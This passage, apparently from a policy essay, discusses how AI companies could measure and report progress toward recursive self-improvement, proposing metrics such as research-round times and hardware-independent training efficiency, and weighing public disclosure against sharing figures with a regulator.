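If half of an explosion passes before the pace of progress has doubled, waiting for an obvious change in benchmark scores could leave very little time to respond. The generation times that Ord wants companies to report could give an earlier warning. If a company's scores rose twice as fast while each round still took three months, it would be getting more out of every round. Rounds shrinking to one month and then to one week would be a much clearer sign that the limit on a very fast jump was loosening.

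Chan and colleagues' forecast depends mainly on how much AI adds to research labour and how far that labour can raise software efficiency without more chips. Task success rates and lines of code are poor measures of either. More useful figures would include the growth in training efficiency excluding gains from new hardware, how much compute the experiments behind that growth used, and the share of research that AI completes without human correction. A company could also repeat the same research tasks every few months with a fixed amount of compute to see whether AI was learning more from each experiment.

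OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's redactions show why that may be difficult, since the measurements that would give the earliest warning could also help a competitor move faster. Companies could instead give the full figures to a regulator or an independent evaluator and publish only the overall trend, though everyone else would then have to trust the judgement of whoever saw the full figures.
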